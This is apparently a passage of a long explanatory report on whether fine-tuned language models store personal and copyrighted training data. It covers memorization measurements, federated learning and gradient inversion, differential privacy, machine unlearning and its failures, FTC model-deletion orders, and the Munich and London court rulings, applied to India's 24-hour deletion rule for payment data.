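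Training an adapter generally causes less memorization than full fine-tuning. Wang and Li fine-tuned small GPT-2 models on scientific papers. When the training data included 20 copies of each paper, more than half of the text generated by a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased that data, compared with almost none for adapters. But in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) found clear memorization when they trained adapters on larger models. They added real medical records to the training data of a Llama model with 3 billion weights and counted how many test passages it completed word for word.

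| Adapter's rank | Records included once | Records included ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.05% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 48.95% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 49.81% |

The model's accuracy on medical questions was between 51% and 54% at every rank, so a low rank reduced memorization with little loss of accuracy. But a low rank does not guarantee that personal details can't be extracted. Noor and colleagues used rank 16 and still extracted many of the details that appeared often, perhaps because short phone numbers and addresses are easier to memorize than long passages, and because they trained the model specifically to supply those details.

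What the model has to predict matters as much as repetition. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-weight model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They planted 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference that the model had to include in its answer. When the question contained the reference, the model learned to copy it, and exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. When the researchers blacked out the reference in the question, the model had to memorize it, and typical exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits within 16 appearances.

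A model can leak personal data even when its task never requires it to output them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using German hospital letters and synthetic financial texts. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output names from the hospital letters. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step much larger. A correct name was not always evidence of memorization. Given a name's first letter and the preceding text, a 1-billion-weight model produced 15 different correct names both before and after fine-tuning.

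A low exposure score for one artificial account number planted in the training data is weak evidence about real ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that references planted four times had a typical exposure of 3.4 bits on their own, but reached the maximum when the data also contained other planted references that appeared more often. Noor and colleagues likewise found that common privacy scores poorly predicted which details they could extract.

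### Keeping the data at home and sending only updates

Federated learning reverses the arrangement, so that the model travels and the records stay at home. A central server sends the current weights to each participant, for example three banks. Each bank trains the model on its own records and returns only an update, which contains either gradients or changes to the weights. The server then averages the updates:

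*W*(new) = *W*(old) + Σₖ *p*ₖ · Δ*W*ₖ

Here Δ*W*ₖ is the change from bank *k*, and *p*ₖ is that bank's share of the average, often based on how much data the bank has. The server sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

Banks calculate updates from their records, so the updates can reveal those records. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual attack. Someone who has the model and a bank's update starts with random text, calculates the update that text would produce, and keeps adjusting the text until the two updates match.

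Early attacks of this kind recovered part of the training text of BERT, an older language model, according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025). A later attack, DAGER, reconstructed entire batches of text exactly, according to *SOMP* (2026). Reconstruction becomes harder as an update combines more records, and *SOMP* presents a method designed for that case. *TIGER* (2026) warns that failed attacks may understate the risk, because some existing methods stop working after small numerical changes to the update.

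Participants can use encryption to ensure that the server sees only the combined update. Bossy and colleagues found that this added very little computing time. But the encryption doesn't prevent the attack presented in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), where one participant reconstructs other participants' text from the combined updates.

The finished model can also memorize the records. In Bossy and colleagues' experiments with three participants, full fine-tuning still led to substantial memorization. Using adapters reduced it by up to a factor of ten. Under a ban on storage abroad, a foreign server could delete each update by the deadline and still keep payment data in the averaged weights.

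### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. Suppose *D* is a dataset that contains the Pune customer's complaint and *D*′ is the same dataset without it. Training is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results and every such pair of datasets,

Pr[training on *D* gives a result in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[training on *D*′ gives a result in *S*] + *δ*

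The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger protection. At *ε* = 0 and *δ* = 0, including the complaint does not change the probability of any result. At *ε* = 2, it can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance *δ*. At *ε* = 5 the factor is about 148, and at *ε* = 8 it is almost 3,000.

Even with these factors, differential privacy gives strong protection against someone trying to recover a long random number. Suppose the complaint contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else. Without the complaint in the training data, one guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. With *ε* = 2, training on the complaint can raise this to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus *δ*. The protection is weaker for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company used the complaint. If someone starts out 50% sure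 that it did, a model with *ε* = 2 could make them up to 88% sure. Differential privacy is therefore better at preventing retrieval than at hiding that a record was used, which suits a ban on storage.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by modifying the training procedure. The software calculates a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any that exceeds a set length (clipping), sums the gradients and adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later calculations on the protected result cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original data again. In the standard procedure, the guarantee covers the checkpoints and the optimizer's running averages as well as the final weights.

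However, the guarantee usually applies to one record, and a customer may have many. If ten records contain the same account number, the limit for all ten is ten times *ε*. With *ε* = 2 per record, the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer rules out an almost even chance of guessing the nine-digit number, even if *δ* is zero. To protect a customer, the company has to limit the combined influence of all that customer's records, which typically requires more noise or more data.

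Models often leak far less than the mathematical limit allows. Noor and colleagues trained their four models with *ε* = 5 and extracted none of the planted details, even those with 50 copies, for which the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. Ten random attempts per detail also failed. Clipping without noise was less reliable, and in Gemma 3 it increased extraction at 50 copies from 62% to 83%. Carlini and colleagues earlier found that even a tiny amount of noise, with *ε* in the millions, kept a planted number's exposure at about 3 bits, compared with 31 without protection. Stronger attacks might still succeed.

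### What differential privacy costs

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counting repeated sequences separately. The developers tested about a million training passages and found no memorization, whereas every Gemma model without this protection showed some. But VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly in a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The developers compare its overall performance to that of models from about five years earlier.

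A company can instead start with an ordinary model and protect only its own records during fine-tuning. Any data the model memorized earlier stay in it, but a payment company mainly has to worry about the data it sends. The table shows how much this reduced performance in Noor and colleagues' experiments at *ε* = 5. One task was to sort news articles into four topics, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

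| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 78% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 89% | 48% | 54% | 32% |

The losses ranged from 7 to 41 percentage points, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing on the sentence pairs. The largest of the four models lost the least, but four small models are too few to predict how much a much larger one would lose. In Szep and colleagues' tests on the hospital letters, differential privacy reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, but training was unstable and the results varied considerably between runs.

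Researchers are trying to reduce the loss of quality that comes with private fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adapters generally offered the best balance of privacy and quality. Dong (2026) writes in *DP-SelFT* that earlier private methods still did substantially worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even with adapters, and reports a better balance from choosing which parts of the model to train.

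### A week of training on Indian payments

Suppose the Indian payment company wants a model that detects fraud. Each day for a week, it sends that day's payment records to a provider in the United States, which fine-tunes a model on them and deletes each file within 24 hours of the payments. The company therefore meets RBI's deadline, at least for the files it uploaded.

It still has a problem with the condition, shared by the Indian rule and British Columbia's 2019 exception, that nothing of substance may remain abroad after processing. The new weights and checkpoints remain, and they may contain payment data that someone can retrieve. The experiments suggest little risk to a customer who made one payment that week. An online shop may be at greater risk because its account number could appear in thousands of payments, and RBI's definition covers the recipient's account details.

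The company can reduce the risk by training the model to answer only "fraud" or "no fraud", so that it never has to produce an account number. It could also use a low-rank adapter and make a single pass over the data. But RBI's rule has no exception for small amounts of data, and the company cannot show that the model retains none. If retrievable data count as stored, the company breaks the rule whenever an account number can be recovered from the model.

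Differential privacy could solve this for individual customers if the company applied it to all of a customer's payments together and chose a small *ε* and *δ*. Protecting shops this way would be harder, because a fraud model may need to learn that one shop is suspicious, and differential privacy limits that kind of learning. The company would probably also catch less fraud. RBI would have to accept a mathematical limit on retrieval as equivalent to deletion, and its published answers do not address this.

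Moving the adapter to India would solve the problem after training, as long as the provider deleted its own copy, any merged weights, the checkpoints and the optimizer's files. The original model could stay in the United States, because LoRA never changed it, but the company would also need a copy in India to run the adapter there. Sending the adapter back to the provider for every query would send any memorized payment data abroad again.

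This might have been enough under British Columbia's 2019 text, which set no fixed deadline, but it could come too late in India. By Wednesday, the adapter may contain payment data from Monday, so the company could be in breach before the week of training ends. To avoid this without relying on differential privacy, the company would have to train the model in India.

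## Can memorized data be deleted from a model?

A duty to delete data usually means that the data must be gone by a deadline and that an auditor can check this. India's rule for payment data allows at most 24 hours. California's privacy act gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. In an ordinary database, an engineer can delete a customer's record in minutes and show the auditor that a search no longer finds it. A model's weights contain no record to search for, so deletion takes longer and is much harder to demonstrate.

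A developer can always discard the model and train a new one without the record. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so hardly anyone would do this for one customer. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less time and computation.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define the goal by comparing two models. A developer trains one of them on a dataset *D* and then makes it unlearn the records *F*. The other model never sees *F*. If *A* is the training procedure and *U* is the unlearning procedure, unlearning is exact when, for every set *S* of possible models,

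Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) is in *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) is in *S*]

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the records. Two runs on the same data can produce different weights, and runs on different data could produce the same ones. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the weights alone whether a developer ever used a record, and has to examine the procedure the developer followed.

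Approximate unlearning only requires the altered model to be similar to one retrained without the data. Certified removal, its strictest form, limits how much the probability of obtaining any given model can differ between unlearning and retraining, much as in differential privacy. The proofs rest on assumptions that rarely hold for large language models, and Bourtoule and colleagues consider the approach effective for simple models such as linear regression. With language models, developers usually adjust the weights and then test whether the result behaves like a retrained model, without a proven limit on how much of the data remains.

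### Retraining one part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting how much of the system each record can affect. Suppose a company has 100,000 payment records:

1. The company divides them at random into five shards of 20,000 and trains a separate model on each shard.
2. It divides each shard into four slices of 5,000. The shard's model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, then on slices 1 to 3, and finally on all four. The company saves the weights after each stage.
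3. To classify a new payment, the company runs all five models and takes a majority vote.
4. To delete a record, it returns to the weights it saved just before the record's slice came in. It then repeats the later stages without the record and discards the old versions.

With one pass per stage, training each shard takes 5,000 + 10,000 + 15,000 + 20,000 = 50,000 single-record steps, so training all five takes 250,000. The number of steps needed to delete one record depends on its slice.

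| Slice that contains the record | Stages to repeat | Approximate steps | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 50,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 45,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 35,000 | 14% |
| 4 | 4 | 20,000 | 8% |

Sharding loses most of its advantage when many people ask for deletion at once. Deleting ten records picked at random would affect about 4.5 of the five shards on average.

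Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. In theory, this can make a single deletion up to 510 times as fast as full retraining. When they processed several requests, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

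A majority vote works well for labels such as "fraud" and "no fraud", but is awkward for a model that writes text. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes an exact method for language models that doesn't use a vote. During training, the software logs which records it used at each step, along with the random seeds and other settings. To delete some records, it reloads weights saved before any of them were used and repeats the rest of the run with blanks in their place.

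On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay matched a separate reference run in every weight and in the optimizer's files. It took almost as long as the original run (3,136 seconds compared with 3,183) because the deleted records were a random 5% of the data and one of them had appeared near the start. Deleting even one randomly placed record requires repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 requires repeating about 95%.

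Developers can also confine groups of records to separate adapters, or put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. All of these methods require planning before training, so they cannot remove data from a model whose developer did not prepare for deletion.

### Changing the weights of a finished model

Most unlearning research on language models adjusts the weights of a finished model, which takes very little computation compared with retraining. The developer needs the text that the model should forget and usually some text that it should still know.

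Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Training raises the probability of each token in a passage, whereas gradient ascent lowers it. Because nothing in the calculation makes it stop, it can continue until the model no longer writes sensible text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this by treating the passage as an example of a bad answer. Its method, NPO, minimises

loss = (2/*β*) · log(1 + *r*^*β*)

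where *r* is the passage's current probability divided by its original probability, and *β* is a setting, often 0.1. Compared with gradient ascent, each step lowers the passage's probability with a relative strength of 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*). At the start, *r* is 1 and the two methods are equally strong. Once the passage has become 10 billion times less probable, *r*^*β* is 0.1 and the strength has fallen to 18%. The changes therefore fade out before they do as much damage.

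Other methods alter the model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute. One of them, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model to produce a neutral hidden state when it processes the unwanted text, which leaves later layers less information to use. Developers often combine these methods with ordinary training on the text the model should keep.

### How well approximate methods work

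To test unlearning, researchers need to know what a model would be like if it had never seen the data. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 fictional authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, so a model could know these authors only from the researchers' training data. None of the methods they tried effectively made a model forget some of the fictional authors.

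*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the removal of real news articles and the Harry Potter books from models. It checked whether a model could still recite the removed text or answer questions about it, whether an outsider could tell that the model had once trained on it, and how well the model still worked. The table shows some of the results for news articles, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct text.

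| Model | Reciting removed articles | Questions about removed articles | Questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO plus training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

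The retrained model is the standard to match. It scores above zero because a model can guess common words without having seen an article. Models treated with only gradient ascent or only NPO scored zero even on the articles they were supposed to keep, so both methods had ruined the model. With added training on the kept articles, NPO stopped the model from reciting the articles meant to be removed, but the model could still answer many questions about them.

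The models also got worse as the text to forget increased from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and with each further request. Repeated requests would be a particular problem for a payment company, which would have to make one every day.

Results have improved since then. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on the invented authors, using a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. A model that had never seen the removed authors scored 0.58. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, came close with 0.53, and RMU scored 0.52. The original NPO scored only 0.15, mainly because an outsider could easily tell which authors it had unlearned. The ranking depends heavily on how one combines the scores.

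Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, added a criterion that matters to an auditor, which is whether the provider can produce evidence of the deletion. They measure this by how much less probable a passage has become, averaged over its *n* tokens:

*G* = (1/*n*) · Σ [log *p*(token | original model) − log *p*(token | unlearned model)]

A provider with good evidence can show a large *G* for the deleted data and a *G* near zero for everything else. None of the eleven methods tested did well on all four of forgetting, usefulness, privacy and evidence.

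The paper's own addition raised the average scores for forgetting and usefulness from about 0.75 to about 0.90. It has the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts with a high *G*. The provider therefore has to keep the original model, with the customer's data still in its weights, which would defeat the purpose of deletion under a ban on storage abroad.

### How removed data can return

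Providers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. Models that had undergone unlearning with methods designed to keep them useful retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

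This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the software rounds every weight in the group to a multiple of 0.8/2³, or 0.1. If unlearning has changed a weight from 0.234 to 0.226, both values become 0.2 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the multiples are 0.00625 apart, so the two values remain different. Developers could make larger changes, but these tend to damage the rest of the model.

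More recent unlearning methods withstand rounding better. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) concentrate the changes in an adapter so that they are large enough to survive 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that changing only the layers that matter most for forgetting makes unlearning substantially more resistant to rounding.

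Further training can also restore removed material, sometimes even when the new text is unrelated. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models relearned the removed facts faster than a model that had never seen them, which suggests that traces remained. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, now measures how well removal withstands rounding and further training.

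An auditor who only asks a model questions can miss such traces. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model's hidden states before and after unlearning, and reports that unlearning methods can appear effective while the model retains the data internally. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that an image model can pass checks that look only at its outputs, even if it has not changed internally.

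### Removing data and suppressing outputs

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals: removing the effect of certain data on a model's weights, and keeping certain content out of its answers. Most methods for language models are designed for the second goal, so a model that no longer recites a record may still contain it.

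Achieving the first goal does not guarantee the second either. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of him. A model can also produce a real phone number that was never in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Producing that number would not breach a ban on storage, because the model is not storing it. Keeping a number in the weights could breach the ban even if the number never appears in an answer.

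The clearest example of suppression is an output filter, a program that checks each answer and blocks unwanted content before the user sees it. A provider can install one quickly, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Bogen and colleagues also point out that a provider may have to keep the information to recognise and block it. To block a customer's mobile number, for instance, the provider might need a list containing it. Storing only a hash would not help much, because Indian mobile numbers have ten digits and a computer can hash every possible number to find a match.

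Suppression may still be enough for some laws. In a 2019 ruling on requests to remove links from Google's search results, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide the links from people searching by name within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Hiding the links was a sensible remedy because the harm came from people finding the information. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance, so they expect that courts and regulators will often have to settle for reasonable efforts.

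This argument is weaker under India's rule, which forbids storage itself. The RBI could decide that a blocked account number does no harm to its supervision, but the rule still requires operators to delete the data from foreign systems. British Columbia's 2019 exception would have raised the same difficulty because it did not allow processing to result in storage abroad.

### Orders to delete whole models

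The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided the problem of partial deletion by ordering companies to destroy entire models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came from illegally collected Facebook data.

The FTC's settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, followed in January 2021. Mintz reports that it gave the company 90 days to destroy every model and algorithm it had built, even partly, from illegally collected user data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the settlement covered algorithms because their abilities come from the data used to build them. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep that benefit.

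Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* points to a third early case. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built from data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. In December 2023, the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms developed from images in its facial recognition system.

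These orders depend on whether the company used the data to build the model, not on whether the model memorized it, so nobody has to extract a photograph from the weights. Destroying the model file is also easier to check than unlearning. But Bogen and colleagues consider destroying a model an extreme response to a single person's deletion request, since a model usually draws on data from thousands of people or more.

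The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other authorities and litigants have begun to invoke the remedy. The FTC may now use it less. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

### Deletion within 24 hours

Suppose the Indian payment company sends Monday's records to its American provider, which uses them to fine-tune a model. The provider must delete the data from its computers by Tuesday.

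| Method | Possible within 24 hours? | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | For fine-tuning, often; for a large model from scratch, no | Records of the new training run |
| Shards or replay | Often for fine-tuning, if the provider prepared for it | Records of the procedure; for replay, also an exact match with a reference run |
| Gradient ascent, NPO or RMU | Usually | Tests that can miss remaining data |
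| Output filter | Yes | None that the data are gone |
| Deleting the fine-tuned weights | Yes | A hash showing that the provider is using the original model again |

The main obstacle to exact unlearning after fine-tuning is that it requires the rest of the training data. The retraining itself may take only a few hours. Researchers designed shards and replay for a service that deletes one customer's data and keeps everyone else's, but India's rule requires the provider to delete every payment record. Once Monday's file is gone, the provider has no other payments from Monday to retrain on. Removing the influence of all the payments would mean going back to the original model, before fine-tuning.

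If the fine-tuning produced a separate adapter, the provider can restore the original model in minutes by deleting the adapter and the other files from the training run. An auditor who recorded a hash of the original weights before fine-tuning can compare it with a hash of the weights in use afterward. A match would not prove that the provider has no other copy of the adapter, but an auditor faces the same uncertainty with an ordinary database.

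This kind of deletion can meet the deadline, but the company also loses everything the model learned. To avoid this loss, the company could have the provider train a new adapter each day and send it to India before the deadline, then combine the adapters there.

If a customer's complaint was in the original training data of a large model, no current method could remove it from the model within 24 hours and prove that it was gone. Retraining would take far too long, and approximate unlearning can leave traces. The more informative audits compare the model before and after unlearning, so the provider would have to keep the old model, including the complaint, until the audit ended.

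## Do courts treat a model as a stored copy of its training data?

If nobody can show that a provider has removed a customer's record from a model, it matters whether the law treats a model that can reproduce the record as storing it. Courts have faced this question in copyright cases about song lyrics, melodies and photographs. On 11 November 2025, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs because the models could reproduce those lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that an image model contained no copies of the photographs used to train it.

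None of these judges had to interpret a localization law, and copyright law has a different purpose, so a central bank need not follow their rulings. But the judges did have to decide when a model's weights contain a text, and one part of EU copyright law works much like a law that permits processing but forbids storage.

### Analysis without storage in copyright law

The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Under the directive, something physical counts as a copy if it holds the work and people can perceive the work from it, with a machine if necessary, even if it contains no readable file.

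An AI company can copy a work when it collects training data, when training encodes the work in the weights, and when the model outputs it. Lemley and Cooper write that courts and litigants paid little attention to the copy in the weights until November 2025. Courts had generally rejected the argument, made by some American authors, that a model is a derivative work, or adaptation, of everything in its training data. The weights matter most for a ban on storage abroad, because the provider can delete the training files and send the outputs back to the home country.

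A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. It defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Companies may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires, much as an Indian payment operator may process a payment abroad but not leave the data there. When a developer claims this exception for a model that has memorized a work, a court must decide whether the memorized text is a result of the analysis or a copy the developer has kept.

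### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German collecting society, licenses music on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the text or refrain of each song, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, returned the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.

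OpenAI argued that its models do not store or copy particular training data. It said that the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, that the model only strings together probable words, and that the user who writes a prompt is responsible for the answer.

The Munich Regional Court I rejected all of this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the main passages of the judgment, which proceeds in four steps:

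1. The outputs matched the lyrics in the training data, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The models had therefore memorized them.
2. Because the models could reproduce the lyrics, the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the weights. How memorization works in detail could remain open, as could the choice between calling it storage, copying or a reflection of learned patterns.
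3. It did not matter that the weights represent the lyrics as probabilities, because people could perceive the lyrics indirectly, by using the chatbot.
4. The mining exception did not apply. It covers evaluating texts for information such as syntax and common terms, but the models had taken in the lyrics whole.

GEMA did not have to identify which numbers in the weights held a given lyric, because the court considered only what someone could get out of the model. The court could therefore avoid the dispute over whether weights store, compress or merely learn from training data. If a model outputs a song on request, it contains the song under any of those descriptions.

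*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the mining exception covers converting collected texts into a training dataset, but not the training that then reproduces works in the model. The court refused to read the exception more broadly to promote innovation because it considered the wording clear.

OpenAI has to pay damages, disclose how it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and stop reproducing them in its models and their outputs. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as forbidding storage of the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply with that part by running the models on servers in Virginia, but it would still have to keep the lyrics out of its answers. India's rule, by contrast, allows the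 data to stay only on servers in India.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's second case, against the American company Suno, concerned a model that generates music. The same chamber of the Munich court decided it on 31 July 2026. The claim covered the compositions, but not the recordings, of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno accepted that its training data included the songs and that it had extracted them from YouTube.

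GEMA's staff entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, without specifying the melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt until the generator produced something very close to the original. This took 176 attempts for "Atemlos" and 124 for "Big in Japan", but only 14, 12, 8 and 4 for the other songs, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports.

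According to Conventus Law, Suno replied that its weights held only learned patterns and could not store even 1% of the training data. Even if that is true, it does little to help Suno, because GEMA had to prove that the model held six songs. The training data contained millions of complete recordings, and 1% of just one million is 10,000.

The chamber compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files, which discard detail that people barely notice. An MP3 is still a copy of a song even though it cannot restore the original recording exactly. Suno's software had cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and encoded features such as volume and timbre, deliberately dropping some detail. The chamber ruled that a song can be fixed in the probabilities a model computes from such data.

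It also addressed the objection that the generator gives a different answer each time. The variation comes from the software that picks among the possibilities the model has calculated, so the weights can hold fixed content even though the output is random.

The evidence was weaker than in the OpenAI case. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that GEMA documented the outputs that were most strikingly similar. Generating 176 pieces of pop music and keeping the closest one is more likely to produce a chance resemblance than generating just one. A good control would run the same number of prompts for songs written after the model was trained, as Cooper and colleagues did with books published in 2025. The judges instead refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, compared the music themselves, and found the similarities too extensive and specific to be coincidental. Their finding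 is more persuasive for the song that took four attempts than for "Atemlos".

The number of attempts did matter for one of GEMA's claims. Authors have a right to control on-demand access to their works. The chamber held that Suno had not infringed this right, because a user who may need 176 attempts to get the song cannot get it on demand. It upheld GEMA's claim under a broader right of communication to the public. The chamber therefore treated a song as stored in the model even though a user could not count on retrieving it.

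Suno could not rely on the mining exception either, because the copies in the model were not used for further analysis and the company had circumvented YouTube's technical protection to get the recordings. The chamber added that if developers cannot yet prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works. By the same reasoning, India's permission to process payment data abroad would not cover fine-tuning a model on that data unless the company can keep the model from memorizing it. The chamber also rejected a defence under the EU's exemption for temporary copies, because the copies had independent economic significance.

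### Training in the United States, storage in Germany

Suno trained its model in the United States and keeps copies of it on servers in Germany so that German users get faster answers. The chamber treated these as separate acts and applied American law to the training and German law to the German copies. The songs were therefore stored in Germany, although no training took place there.

The chamber relied on a provision in Germany's law on collecting societies to rule on the American training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the chamber read the provision as letting such societies, but not publishers or record labels, include related infringements abroad in a German lawsuit. The chamber then decided for itself that the training was not fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United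 States. Courts elsewhere may not follow this part of the ruling, because it depends on an unusual German statute and on a German court's reading of American law.

The ruling on the German servers is easier to apply to other laws. Under it, a memorized work is stored wherever there is a copy of the weights, regardless of where the model was trained or who uses it. If a provider copies a fine-tuned model to data centres in Ohio, Dublin and Singapore, any payment data the model has memorized are in all three places. An Indian operator would have to find out about each copy, including those the provider made only to shorten response times.

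### Getty Images and the model that stored no photographs

The London company Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the company for training the model on Getty's photographs. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, so it dropped its claims about the training and the outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

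Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. Under British law, a company is liable if it imports or deals in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because producing its weights in the UK would have required copying Getty's photographs. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the model was a copy of the photographs or stored any of them.

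On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. She accepted that an article can store a copy in any electronic medium, including the cloud, but held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. She cited *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's photographs, so they were not an infringing copy, even though Stability AI had copied photographs to train the model.

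The judge concluded that the weights stored no photographs partly because the weights were so small. The image collection behind the model took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1. As with Suno's argument about 1%, this does not rule out copies of individual photographs. The judge accepted that such models can memorize images, such as watermarks that occur very often in the training data, but Getty presented no evidence that the model had memorized any of the photographs in the case.

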